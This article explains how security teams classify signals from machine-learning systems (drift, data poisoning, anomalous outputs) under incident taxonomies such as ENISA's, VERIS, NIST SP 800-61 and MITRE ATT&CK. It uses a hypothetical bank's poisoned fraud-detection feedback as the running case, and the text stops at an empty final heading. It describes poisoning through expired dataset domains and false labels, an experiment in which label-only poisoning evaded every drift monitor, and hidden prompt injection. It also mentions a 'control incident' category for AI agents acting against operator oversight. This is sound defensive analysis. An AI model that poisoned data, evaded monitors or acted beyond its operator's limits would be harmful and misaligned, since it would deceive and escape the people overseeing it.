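# Classifying Machine-Learning Threat Indicators in Cybersecurity Incident Taxonomies

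## What are incident categories for, and which machine-learning signals have to be sorted?

An incident taxonomy is a fixed set of categories or fields that an organisation uses to record, count and route its security incidents. Typical categories are malicious code, intrusion and loss of availability. Security teams use them in the first hours of an incident to decide who should deal with it, and later to report it and compare incidents from year to year. Organisations that run machine-learning systems also receive signals from those systems. For example, a fraud detector may flag fewer payments than it did last month, somebody may find altered records in a training set, or a chatbot may give an answer its operator never intended. These signals are hard to sort because an attack, a technical fault and an ordinary change in customers' behaviour can all produce the same reading on a monitor.

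Most incident categories relate to three properties that information security protects. The usual definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) builds on them in a proposed scheme for reporting AI security incidents. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, entities or processes; a thief who copies a customer file breaches it. Integrity means accuracy and completeness, which an intruder damages by altering account balances. Availability means that authorised users can reach and use a system on demand, which an attacker can prevent by flooding a website with traffic. The ISO definition of integrity does not refer to an attacker, so a clerk's typing error damages integrity just as a forgery does. This breadth matters when the record is a set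 of training data.

### From a measurement to a category

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes incident response guidance that many organisations outside government also follow. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. It defines an adverse event as one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts as well as an attack.

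An incident is narrower. Nelson and colleagues use the definition in a 2014 US federal statute, which covers an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, or that violates (or is about to violate) the law, security policies or acceptable-use rules. Bieringer and colleagues count an effect on an AI system as an AI security incident only if it also leads to harm, for instance to people's health, property or legal rights. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, US agencies added the "control incident" in October 2026, for significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight. A control incident originates in the AI system itself, whereas the statute's definition is meant for systems that somebody else attacks.

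"Vulnerability" and "indicator" are easy to confuse with "incident". A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody may exploit or trigger by accident, and it can exist in a system for years without any incident. Bieringer and colleagues recommend separate but linked records for vulnerabilities and incidents, since one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. An indicator is a measurement or trace that suggests an incident may have happened or be under way. It is evidence about a cause, not the cause itself. Security staff mostly work with "indicators of compromise", which point to an attack in particular, such as the address of a server that criminals use or the digital fingerprint of a known malicious file.

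Nelson and colleagues describe how a signal comes to be assigned a category. Software monitors networks, computers, data and user activity for deviations from what the organisation expects. It usually finds so many that more software has to filter them before a person looks. The remaining deviations become alerts for the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, and some alerts open a ticket automatically. An analyst compares the alert with other logs and with intelligence about known attackers, then applies the organisation's own incident criteria. The analyst declares an incident if the event meets those criteria; otherwise the alert is treated as a false positive or passed to somebody else as a maintenance task. After a declaration, responders check that an incident has occurred, estimate its severity and urgency, and then review it in more detail to assign it a type,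 such as data breach, ransomware, account takeover or denial of service.

The team first decides whether the event is an incident, then which type it is. It usually makes both judgements before it has a full explanation, because root-cause analysis comes after the organisation has declared an incident. This order does little harm with ransomware, where the ransom demand shows the type, but a falling metric on a model's dashboard doesn't show what type of incident it might be. Nelson and colleagues note that anomalies may have "benign or malicious foundations", and that some incidents take deep technical knowledge to find.

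### What the category decides

The type of an incident largely determines who works on it. Incident handlers take part in almost every case and bring in others as needed: lawyers where a law or contract is at stake, human resources where an employee may be responsible, the owners of the affected systems and data, and press officers if the public is likely to hear about the incident. Nelson and colleagues list engineers, administrators and software developers among the technical staff but do not name data scientists, who are often the people who could tell whether a model has simply gone out of date.

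Teams also use the type to choose a playbook, a set of prepared steps for a particular scenario. For ransomware, a team isolates the infected machines and checks its backups, and for an account takeover, it disables the account and looks for what the intruder did with it. Neither playbook is much use against a corrupted training set, where the team would have to find out which records are false and which versions of the model were trained on them.

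The category also affects reporting. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to notify regulators, affected customers and law enforcement according to the rules for their sector and location, and many of those rules apply only to certain kinds of incident. Finally, the category determines what an organisation counts. Nelson and colleagues recommend that managers consider past incidents when they revise their security strategy. If an engineer closes an attack on a model as a routine performance problem, the attack will be missing from that history, and managers will set next year's budget as if the threat did not exist. Conversely, a security team that opens an incident for every seasonal dip in a model's output has less time for real intrusions.

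### How a model is trained, deployed and retrained

In machine learning, an algorithm derives rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them. To build a fraud detector, engineers collect past payments and label each one "fraud" or "legitimate". During training, the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The engineers then test the model on payments they held back. If the results are good enough, they deploy the model by connecting it to live payments and letting its scores influence what happens to them.

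Testing a model before deployment cannot settle how it will behave afterwards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 and on 87 papers, reports that most tests take place in controlled settings and miss the variety of real use. Operators therefore monitor the model in service. They record its normal behaviour as a baseline, choose a threshold for how far it may depart from that baseline, and set an alarm for anything beyond the threshold. Workshop participants were unsure about both the baseline and the threshold.

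Accuracy would be the most direct measure, but the operator needs the right answers to calculate it, and Rao and colleagues report that these often arrive late, cost too much or never come. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer reads a statement weeks later. Until then, it watches substitutes that are available immediately, such as the average payment amount or the share of payments the model flags. A change in a substitute shows that something is different, but not whether the model's decisions have become worse.

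Operators retrain their models on newer data because the world changes. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with the Federal Bureau of Investigation and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends regular retraining as a normal part of maintenance. Many systems take some of the new data from their own users. For example, a customer who answers "yes, that was me" to a query about a suspicious payment also supplies a label for the next version of the model. An attacker can therefore reach the training data through user feedback. The agencies advise operators to protect this feedback to the same standard as the original training set, because a model learns its decision logic from data and an attacker who manipulates the data can change that logic.

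### Drift, poisoning and anomalous output

Model drift is a change over time in a deployed model's performance or behaviour, whatever the cause. The operator sees a measure move outside its usual range, such as accuracy falling when predictions are checked against the true answers, or the mix of outputs shifting. Engineers distinguish two changes that often cause drift.

Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs a model receives. For example, payments may become larger on average, or more of them may come from abroad. An operator can detect drift without knowing the correct outputs, using statistical tests that compare recent inputs with the training data. NSA and its partners call degradation from data drift natural and expected. They list possible causes such as a data source switching from miles to kilometres, or a new kind of malware appearing in an antivirus model's inputs.

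Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. The agencies give the example of a merger, after which employees begin to open files that used to belong to another company. A security model that learned to treat such access as suspicious will now raise false alarms. The agencies file this example under data drift along with the other two, so even official guidance does not use the terms consistently. The distinction still matters in practice, because the correct answers may change while the inputs look the same, and a monitor that checks only inputs can miss this altogether.

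Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data to change its behaviour. NSA and its partners describe a technique in which an attacker buys expired web domains that a public image dataset still points to and replaces the pictures there. They write that this can cost as little as 60 US dollars for some datasets. The operator often sees nothing during the attack. Later signs may include a record that does not match its stored fingerprint, a cluster of odd labels from a few accounts, or a model that has become less strict about one kind of case.

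Reliable indicators for poisoning are scarce. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) review what defenders know about attacks on AI and suggest several candidates: suspicious model weights (the internal numbers that training sets), unusual patterns in a dataset, and modified training scripts. The concrete indicators they can reproduce are mostly conventional, such as fingerprints of malicious model files on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site, and a handful of network addresses. A fingerprint helps only against a file that somebody has already caught, so it can't help a company whose own model has learned from corrupted feedback. Krawczyk and colleagues leave the question of which signs reveal a tampered model to future research.

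An anomalous output is a model output that departs from what its operator expects or permits. Unlike drift, which shows up across thousands of cases, it may be a single output, such as a fraud score near the maximum for a rent payment the customer has made every month for years, or a chatbot reply that contains another customer's address. The operator may learn of it from a filter, a complaint or a screenshot on social media. Expected behavior is hard to define for a language model because, as Rao and colleagues note, the model can behave differently each time it receives the same input. A strange reply may come from this variation, a gap in the training data, or prompt injection, which is text placed in a language model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

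Drift and anomalous output are symptoms that an operator can observe, whereas poisoning is a cause that the operator has to infer. Incident schemes and textbooks tend to list all three side by side, as if they were the same kind of thing. One poisoning attack can produce drift, a few anomalous outputs, or no visible symptom until the attacker exploits the change. Most causes of drift, however, have nothing to do with attackers. Data drift falls somewhere between symptom and cause, because a change in the inputs can explain a fall in accuracy and still need explaining itself.

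The mixture makes signals hard to file. The AI Vulnerability Database, an open collection of weaknesses in AI systems, places data drift and concept drift under "performance" and data poisoning under "security", in a matrix that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring in a similar way, with drift under functionality and attacks under security. Each arrangement is reasonable once the cause is known, but an operator with a new alarm doesn't know the cause yet, and different departments may be responsible for the two categories. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was when a monitor detected an anomaly. Another asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" These anonymous remarks come from workshop notes and don't show how common the difficulty is.

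### The bank case

A hypothetical bank uses a model to detect fraudulent payments and retrains it every week on customers' feedback. The model has long flagged about 2.0% of payments. The share then falls to 1.2%, and the drift monitor raises an alert. The model now flags 800 fewer payments in every 100,000, and nobody yet knows how many of those 800 are fraudulent. Three explanations fit the alert.

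| Cause | What happened | Who can put it right | Is it a security incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday spending | Customers make many more ordinary purchases, so suspicious ones form a smaller share | The model's owners, who adjust the expected range | No |
| False feedback | Fraudsters marked their own payments as legitimate, and retraining carried the false labels into the model | The security and fraud teams, together with the model's owners | Yes, an attack by data poisoning |
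| Broken data feed | A field arrives empty or in the wrong units, and the model's scores come out too low | The engineers who run the feed | It depends on the definition: the data are no longer accurate, but nobody has acted without authority |

The percentage in the alert is not enough to explain why the share of flagged payments fell to 1.2%. The share would fall that far if the model still flagged 2,000 payments while the total rose from 100,000 to about 167,000. It would also fall that far if the total stayed at 100,000 and 800 suspicious payments went through without a flag.

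Suppose the fraudsters are responsible. The vulnerability is then a feedback channel that accepts customers' answers without further checks, and it existed long before anyone abused it. The false labels are the cause and the drift alert is an indicator. The incident is the fraudsters' unauthorized damage to the integrity of the training data and the model. On the morning of the alert, the bank's staff have only the indicator. They can send it to the data scientists as a maintenance task or to the security team as a possible attack, and they have less than a week before the next retraining. If the feedback is poisoned, that retraining will add another batch of false labels. If the cause is holiday shopping, halting retraining will leave the bank with a model that hasn't been trained on the season's purchases.

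## Where do these signals land in the existing schemes?

Four long-established schemes sort incidents differently. The European Reference Incident Classification Taxonomy sorts them by the kind of event. VERIS, a vocabulary maintained by Verizon, breaks each incident down into who did what, to which asset and with what effect. The second revision of NIST's incident response guide sorts by the route an attack takes, and MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of the techniques attackers use. The bank's drift alert is therefore classified differently depending on the scheme, and some schemes have no category for it.

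### How each scheme sorts

In May 2017, members of Europe's computer security incident response teams met in The Hague and agreed that they urgently needed one shared reference list. Many teams were using their own variants of the 2003 eCSIRT.net scheme, according to *Reference Incident Classification Taxonomy* (2018), a working paper from ENISA, the European Union's network and information security agency. The working group adopted the latest eCSIRT.net version as its first version and accepts changes only by consensus, according to TF-CSIRT's *Reference Security Incident Taxonomy Task Force*.

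The taxonomy has eleven classes: abusive content, malicious code, information gathering, intrusion attempts, intrusions, availability, information content security, fraud, vulnerable, other and test. Each class contains more specific entries, such as "phishing" under fraud. ENISA considers the classes practical and still current, but says the entries can cause trouble. For example, analysts can no longer reliably tell whether a piece of malware is a virus, a worm or a Trojan, so ENISA advises calling it all malicious code.

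Most classes describe something an attacker does, but two also cover accidents. The description of availability mentions spontaneous failures and human error "without malice or gross neglect". Incidents in the information content security class, which covers unauthorised access to data or changes to them, can also result from human, configuration or software error. Anything that fits nowhere else goes under "other", and growth in that class indicates that the scheme needs revising. The computer security team of the Slovak Ministry of Finance has adopted the same rule.

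In VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), the analyst describes an incident in four fields instead of assigning it a single category. The VERIS overview explains these fields as who is behind the incident (actor), the methods they use (action), the affected devices (asset) and the effect on those devices (attribute). Actors may be external, internal or business partners. Actions include error as well as hacking and malware, so VERIS also covers accidents. In one example from VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance*, an employee loses an unencrypted laptop that holds 16 personal records. The action is "error", the actor is internal and the motive is "NA". The effect is a loss of availability, with a potential loss of confidentiality.

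NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61, Revision 2), by Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, instead lists eight common attack vectors, the routes by which attacks arrive: removable media, attrition (brute force that wears down or overwhelms a system), the web, email, impersonation, improper usage by an authorised user, loss or theft of equipment, and other. The guide offers the list as a starting point for handling procedures, not as a definitive classification of incidents. The list spread anyway, and the security vendor AlienVault reproduces it in its guidance.

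Revision 3, published in April 2025 by Nelson and colleagues, has no such list. Their change log describes a full rewrite, and they explain that the details of incident handling now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one static publication to cover. Email and the web still appear as "common attack vectors", but only in advice on what to monitor. For classifying incidents, the guide gives only four example types, such as ransomware, and leaves each organisation to draw up its own list.

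ATT&CK comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as gaining entry or stealing passwords. Analysts tag an incident with every technique they can identify, so one intrusion may carry a dozen tags. ATT&CK classifies attackers' behaviour rather than incidents, but many teams use its vocabulary when they write up a case.

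Translating between schemes makes that difference clear. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has matched VERIS values to ATT&CK techniques and found that some VERIS values have no clean equivalent. The VERIS project has extended ATT&CK with techniques for every VERIS action that the original leaves out, such as losing a laptop, which isn't an attack.

### AI entries added in 2025 and 2026

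Of the four schemes, ATT&CK has changed most. The security company SCYTHE points to two additions in version 19, "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", which both describe attackers using AI as a tool. Version 19 also mentions prompt injection in the description of another technique. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense quotes a passage from it about attackers who use invisible characters to hide prompt injections in emails or documents.

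MITRE's ATT&CK now covers at least one attack aimed at AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 19, released in April, lists 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for business networks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 20, released on 13 October, lists 227 and 479, and announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". The net increase of nine matches the count in Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, which names AI prompt injection as one of the nine additions. MITRE also keeps a separate catalogue for such attacks, ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional models "do not fully capture" the attack paths that AI introduces.

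The other three schemes have changed less. Version 1002 of the European taxonomy has no entry for models, training data or any kind of AI, although the working group has added other entries since 2018, including "misconfiguration" and "data loss". The VERIS project describes its version 1.3.2 as mainly an update to a few lists of permitted values, and its announcement does not mention AI. NIST's revision 3 has no AI incident types, though *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) discusses possible additions.

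### The bank case in each scheme

The table shows where each possible cause of the bank's alert belongs in each scheme, and where the alert itself belongs on the first morning, when nobody knows the cause. Entries with an asterisk are interpretations, and the rest follow directly from the scheme's wording or scope.

| Scheme | Holiday spending | False feedback | Broken data feed | Cause unknown |
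|---|---|---|---|---|
| European taxonomy | No incident; "Other: Uncategorised" if the team records it anyway* | "Information Content Security: Unauthorised modification of information"* | "Information Content Security: Data loss" if the field is empty; no entry for wrong units* | "Other: Undetermined" |
| VERIS | No record* | Actor external, action hacking, asset web application, attribute integrity* | Actor internal, action error, asset server, attribute integrity* | Actor, action, asset and attribute all "Unknown" |
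| NIST revision 2 | No vector | "Web"* | No vector, or "Improper Usage" if somebody broke a usage policy* | No vector; "Other" covers only attacks |
| NIST revision 3 | No incident* | An incident, but none of the four example types* | Depends on the organisation's own criteria* | A potentially adverse event under analysis |
| MITRE ATT&CK | No technique | "Data Manipulation"* | No technique | No technique |

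False feedback is the only cause with an entry in nearly every row, but each of those categories has to be read somewhat broadly to include it. The European taxonomy's examples of unauthorised modification are an attacker who uses stolen login details and ransomware that encrypts files. The fraudsters, however, logged into their own accounts and answered a question from the bank, so the entry fits only if "unauthorised" covers false answers given through a permitted channel.

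The VERIS entry depends on a similar judgement. VERIS's *Threat Actions* takes its list of hacking methods from a classification by the Web Application Security Consortium, an industry group. That classification includes "abuse of functionality", in which an attacker turns an application's own features against it. Submitting false information through a feedback form is a fair example. A second analyst might reasonably choose "social", the VERIS action for deceiving people, since the fraudsters lied. The objection is that their lies went into a training process and deceived no member of staff.

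In NIST's second revision, this fraud falls under "Web", which covers attacks from a web-based application. "Improper Usage" might otherwise fit, because the fraudsters are authorised users of the bank's website, but its definition excludes anything that another vector already covers. The "Web" label gives little information about the case, since a criminal who defaces the bank's home page would get the same one.

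The broken feed is harder to classify when its values are wrong than when they are missing. "Data loss" is close enough for an empty payment amount, but if the amount arrives in cents instead of euros, no data is missing and nobody has made an unauthorised change. The European taxonomy's "misconfiguration" entry doesn't fit either, because it belongs to the availability class and covers errors that interrupt a service. The bank's model still scored every payment on time, but the scores were wrong. An analyst can still use the parent class, information content security, whose description allows for software error, and leave the more specific entry blank.

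### Why the entries fit badly

The schemes have no natural slot for a model. VERIS describes assets as devices, like the laptop in the earlier example, so an analyst at the bank would have to name the server that runs the model, the database that stores the feedback or the web application that the answers came through. The VERIS project supplies a script that adds a web application to the affected assets whenever an attack arrived through one. The finished record would show a web application with damaged integrity, although the application works correctly and the damage is in the training labels and the model trained on them. Anyone who later searches the bank's records for attacks on models won't find this incident.

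The class "other" usually holds incidents that fit nowhere else, and the European rule usefully treats growth in that class as a warning. A 2016 ENISA study had already concluded that existing taxonomies lacked fields for incidents without malicious intent and for whether an incident is confirmed. The current taxonomy partly fills the second gap with separate entries for "uncategorised" and "undetermined". "Uncategorised" covers a case that the team may understand well but that fits no class, while "undetermined" covers a case whose category the team does not yet know. New AI entries could therefore reduce the number of "uncategorised" cases, but only investigation can reduce the number of "undetermined" ones.

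Both entries belong to the same class, so a yearly total combines them. Suppose the bank records 40 model alarms a year under "other". The total would be the same whether 38 were seasonal and two were attacks, or the reverse. Managers could tell from it that their scheme is incomplete, but not whether they have a security problem.

Several entries presuppose an attack that nobody has yet established. ATT&CK consists of attackers' techniques, so tagging an alert with a technique amounts to claiming that somebody used it. Even NIST's vector "Other" is for attacks that fit none of the remaining vectors, so an analyst who files the drift alert there has already classified it as an attack. VERIS allows more uncertainty. Nearly all of its required fields accept "Unknown", and the project's guide for beginners shows a valid record in which the actor, action, asset and attribute are all unknown.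 That record still lists the incident as "Confirmed", but the field also has a setting for suspected incidents, which would suit the bank better on the first morning.

A record full of unknowns is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone decide who should work on the case. As a partial solution, Nelson and colleagues suggest that teams set priorities by factors such as the importance of the affected asset, the effect on the organisation's work and the prospects for recovery. The bank can judge most of these without knowing the cause. A fraud detector is very important, and the next weekly retraining may make recovery harder, so the alert deserves quick attention however it is eventually classified.

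One case can also fall into several classes. In the European taxonomy, the false labels belong under information content security. The feedback channel, which accepted customers' answers unchecked, is a "vulnerable system". The payments that got through are fraud in the everyday sense, but none of the entries in the fraud class (unauthorised use of resources, copyright, masquerade and phishing) describes payment fraud well. If the fraudsters had used stolen customer accounts, "unprivileged account compromise" would apply as well. ENISA concedes that it isn't always possible to determine the correct classification. Two banks with the same attack could therefore report it in different classes, and a bank that opened a ticket for each part would count the attack several times.

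The first revision of NIST's guide had a category, "Multiple Component", for a single incident that encompasses two or more, such as malicious code that leads to unauthorised access (NIST, 2008). The list of vectors that replaced the categories in 2012 had no equivalent. VERIS is better suited to these incidents because one record can hold several actions and affected attributes, but it does not yet capture their order. The VERIS project is considering a way to record sequence in version 2.0. This would be valuable for poisoning, where the false answers come first, then the retraining, then the missed frauds. Without the order, a reader cannot tell whether the false answers caused the missed frauds or an intruder planted the answers afterwards to hide something.

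### Is drift a loss of integrity?

The table leaves out a more basic disagreement about whether ordinary drift damages integrity, one of the three properties that security protects. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and this definition does not depend on how either was lost. A security manager could therefore argue that a model has lost integrity if its answers have become less accurate, even if the only cause is a change in customers' habits.

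This argument doesn't apply to every drift alarm. In the holiday case, the distribution has drifted, but the flagged share may fall only because customers make more ordinary purchases. Every payment may still receive the same answer it would have in an ordinary month, in which case no answer has become worse.

Concept drift strengthens the argument. Suppose a popular retailer starts billing customers through a foreign company that the bank's model has learned to associate with fraud. The model now wrongly flags 500 more payments in every 100,000. The bank's files record these false suspicions, so by the ISO wording its information is less accurate than before. But the model hasn't changed since its engineers approved it, and each payment record still gives the right amount, sender and recipient.

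Other definitions lead to the opposite answer. Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview*, a guide to VERIS for Australian public agencies, defines integrity as an asset being complete and unchanged from its original or authorised state, content and function. The state and content of the bank's model are unchanged. Its function is less clear. The model computes the same score from the same payment as it always did, which suggests that its function is unchanged, but it does its job less well. The guide's examples of lost integrity are unauthorised insertion, modification and manipulation, so the narrower reading, in which function means what the model computes, seems better. On that reading, the retailer's new billing arrangement would not count as a loss of integrity.

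The broad ISO reading also faces a good objection. In security, accurate information matches the facts, but accuracy in machine learning is the share of predictions that turn out to be right, and no fraud detector reaches 100%. If every wrong prediction were a loss of integrity, the model's ordinary errors would count as incidents from the day the bank deployed it. A defender of the broad reading can answer that only a fall in accuracy below an agreed level should count. Whether an incident had occurred would then depend on where the bank set that level, and participants in NIST's workshops on monitoring were unsure how to set one.

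The Queensland wording has its own difficulty with poisoning because the bank authorises the changes to its model at every weekly retraining. Once the model has been retrained on the fraudsters' false answers, the poisoned model is the product of an approved process, and an investigator who checks only whether it matches the authorised version will find that it does. The investigator can find the damage by applying the authorisation test to the labels instead. The bank invited customers to answer truthfully, so false answers are an unauthorised insertion even when fraudsters submit them through the proper form.

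Recording what has lost integrity would resolve much of the disagreement. Holiday spending need not compromise the data, the model or its outputs. The retailer's change makes some outputs wrong but leaves the data and the model intact. A broken feed corrupts the inputs and then the outputs, while false feedback corrupts the labels, the model trained on them and the outputs. A security team could reasonably assign cases where only the outputs are wrong to the model's owners, and treat corrupted data or an altered model as a security matter. Ordinary drift would then not count as a security incident, but that is a choice about how to apply the ISO definition, because its wording alone does not settle the question.

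The Queensland guide counts a "performance impact" as a loss of availability, but "performance" there refers to speed, as the guide adds "delay or acceleration" in brackets. When engineers say a model's performance has dropped, they usually mean it makes more mistakes, which can happen without any delay, so such a drop isn't enough reason to file drift under availability.

### What "without lawful authority" excludes

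The NIST guide adopts the US federal definition of an incident (44 U.S.C. § 3552), which looks narrower than the ISO wording. An event meets the first part of the definition if it jeopardizes one of the three properties "without lawful authority". The second part covers actual or imminent violations of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable-use rules.

The phrase "without lawful authority" seems to exclude ordinary drift, because it makes most sense when someone could have had authority and did not. Holiday shoppers can lawfully buy presents, and the retailer can move its billing abroad. The fraudsters had no authority to corrupt the bank's labels, so their conduct easily fits the first part.

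NIST's own usage mostly supports a narrow reading of "without lawful authority". Nelson and colleagues treat natural disasters and power failures as adverse events but limit their guide to adverse *cybersecurity* events, and their seven examples of incidents all begin with an attacker. A more literal reading could include any threat to availability that nobody lawfully authorised, such as a flood that destroys a data centre. A broken data feed would then count too, and perhaps even drift that made a model's answers worse.

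Their glossary is less consistent. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an actor or event may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident, "resulting in a security incident or violation of the system's security policy". If an accident can result in a security incident, an incident does not always need an attacker. Nelson and colleagues adapted this entry from a glossary by the Committee on National Security Systems, another federal body, so the mismatch may come from combining two documents rather than a deliberate position. The entry is therefore weak evidence for the broad reading, and the narrow one remains more plausible.

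A signal can also qualify as an incident under the second part of the definition, which does not mention lawful authority and covers violations of an organisation's own security policies. Suppose the bank's security procedures require engineers to test every change to a data feed, and somebody skips the test. The resulting error in units is then part of a policy violation and can count as an incident, though nobody meant any harm. The same error might not count at a bank without such a procedure. Even drift could qualify this way. If a security policy forbids retraining while a drift alarm is open and an engineer retrains anyway, the violation is an incident even if the alarm turns out to have a seasonal cause.

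Organisations can widen or narrow the federal definition of an incident through their own rules, which makes their incident counts hard to compare. A bank with detailed security policies for its models will tend to record more incidents than a bank with none, even if its models are safer.

The two definitions also require different evidence. Once the true answers arrive, the bank can measure accuracy without knowing why it has changed. But it can't tell directly from a fraud report or drift statistic whether somebody acted without lawful authority. To find out, the bank's staff would have to examine the labels, including which accounts supplied them and whether those accounts have anything else in common.

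## Can a drift alarm tell an attack from ordinary change?

A drift alarm alone cannot show whether somebody has attacked a model. Analysts can still learn something from which measures changed and which didn't, and further checks can narrow down the cause. Many of these checks can be done within a week if the operator has kept good records.

### How operators measure drift

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides one variable into bins, such as domestic and foreign payments, and calculates each bin's share of all payments in a reference period (q) and in the recent period (p). The index is a sum over the bins, where ln is the natural logarithm:

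PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

A bin adds nothing if its share has not changed and a positive amount if its share has grown or shrunk, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign. Growth in one bin therefore can't cancel out shrinkage in another.

Suppose the split between domestic and foreign payments shifts from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%. The domestic bin adds (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80 / 0.90), or about 0.012, to the PSI. The foreign bin adds (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 / 0.10), or about 0.069. The PSI is about 0.081, and most of it comes from the foreign bin, whose share doubled.

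*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that financial firms typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, although this threshold has no theoretical grounding or known error rate. By that rule, there would be no alarm if foreign payments rose from 10% to 20% of all payments, because their share would have to reach about 27% to trigger one.

The index is even less sensitive to rare outcomes. In the bank case, the share of flagged payments fell by two-fifths, from 2.0% to 1.2%, but with two bins, flagged and unflagged, the PSI for this change is only about 0.004. The bank's alarm must therefore come from a direct limit on the flagged share, or from an index with much finer bins. PSI is easy to calculate because it needs only the two sets of shares, but it misses any movement within a bin, and the formula is undefined if a bin is empty in either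 period.

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of values, such as last month's payment amounts and this week's, without grouping them into bins. The KS statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 60% of last month's payments were below 50 euros and only 52% of this week's are, the gap at 50 euros is 8 percentage points.

The more payments are compared, the smaller the gap needed for statistical significance. At the usual 5% level, the gap must be about 19 points with 100 payments in each set, but only 0.6 points with 100,000. A large bank will therefore find "significant" drift in almost any week, and most of it will not matter. The standard test also examines only one variable at a time. If large payments and foreign payments each remain as common as before, but payments that are both large and foreign become more frequent, testing size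 and origin separately will miss the change.

Unlike PSI and the KS test, an error-rate monitor needs the correct answers, because it tracks how often the model is wrong. A well-known example is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) describe in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and adjusts the window's length to how long the data have been stable. It compares the average in the older part of the window with the average in the newer part, and signals drift if they differ by more than a threshold.

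An error-rate monitor can detect concept drift that input statistics miss, but only if the labels are correct and only once they arrive, which may take weeks at the bank. Suppose the model correctly flags a fraudster's payment and the fraudster tells the bank, "yes, that was me". The bank records a false alarm, so the measured error rate rises although the model was right. If enough fraudsters do this, the monitor signals drift and the bank retrains the model on the false labels. The new model lets similar payments through, but its decisions match the false labels, so the measured error rate falls and the alarm stops.

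### Why one reading can have several causes

A PSI calculated on a model's inputs measures only changes in those inputs. The fraudsters at the bank change the labels and can leave the amount, time and recipient of every payment as they were. If they do, the PSI would be the same as without the attack. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic, makes the same point about concept drift in general.

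Solozobov tested this on a public set of 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov split 182 days of data into six 30-day windows, trained a simple model on the first, and monitored the other five. The monitors tracked the model's scores, its uncertainty and 52 input features, but not the labels. Solozobov then introduced artificial drift in three ways.

| Artificial change | Windows in which the monitors detected it |
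|---|---|
| Random noise in three input features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the inputs, plus false labels | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 |

By the last window, the relabelling had lowered the recorded fraud rate to 0.2%, compared with 3.4% in the original data. Every monitor still gave the same reading as it did without the false labels. This follows from the design, since neither the inputs nor the model had changed. The experiment therefore confirms a mathematical limit and doesn't measure how often real attacks go unnoticed.

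The false labels lowered the model's measured F1 score without changing its decisions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. In the last window, it was 0.008 with the false labels and 0.142 without them. At the bank, the real damage comes when engineers retrain the model on the false labels, which the experiment didn't do. Retraining changes the model's outputs, so an output monitor may raise an alarm when the input monitors don't, which suggests that the model has changed but its inputs haven't.

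The same experiment shows that a large drift reading need not mean much harm. In the first window with noisy inputs, the feature index reached at least 1.0, five times the usual alarm level, yet the model's F1 score was 0.179, against 0.178 without the noise. The model was already weak, and the noise might have hurt a better model's performance more.

Seasonal changes can have the same effect. If payments to gift shops rise from 10% to 30% of the total in December, the PSI is 0.27, which is above the usual alarm level. The fraud model may still classify each of those payments correctly. An operator who ranked the bank's alarms by PSI would place this seasonal change above the fraud.

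"Natural" drift can also involve criminals. According to *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, concept drift in that field comes from both benign and malicious changes, and mainly from the continual evolution of malware. A fraud gang that switches from a few large payments to many small ones changes the relation between payments and their correct labels in much the same way. The gang is committing fraud, but it hasn't tampered with the bank's model or data. Proof that criminals caused a drift alarm is therefore not necessarily proof of poisoning, and the case might belong with the fraud team rather than in the record of attacks on models.

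The intention behind an input can be just as unclear. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a 2022 expert workshop, gives the example of people who wear sunglasses, which makes them harder for a facial recognition system to identify. The effect on the system is the same whether they wear them to avoid identification or to block the sun.

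### How many alarms are attacks?

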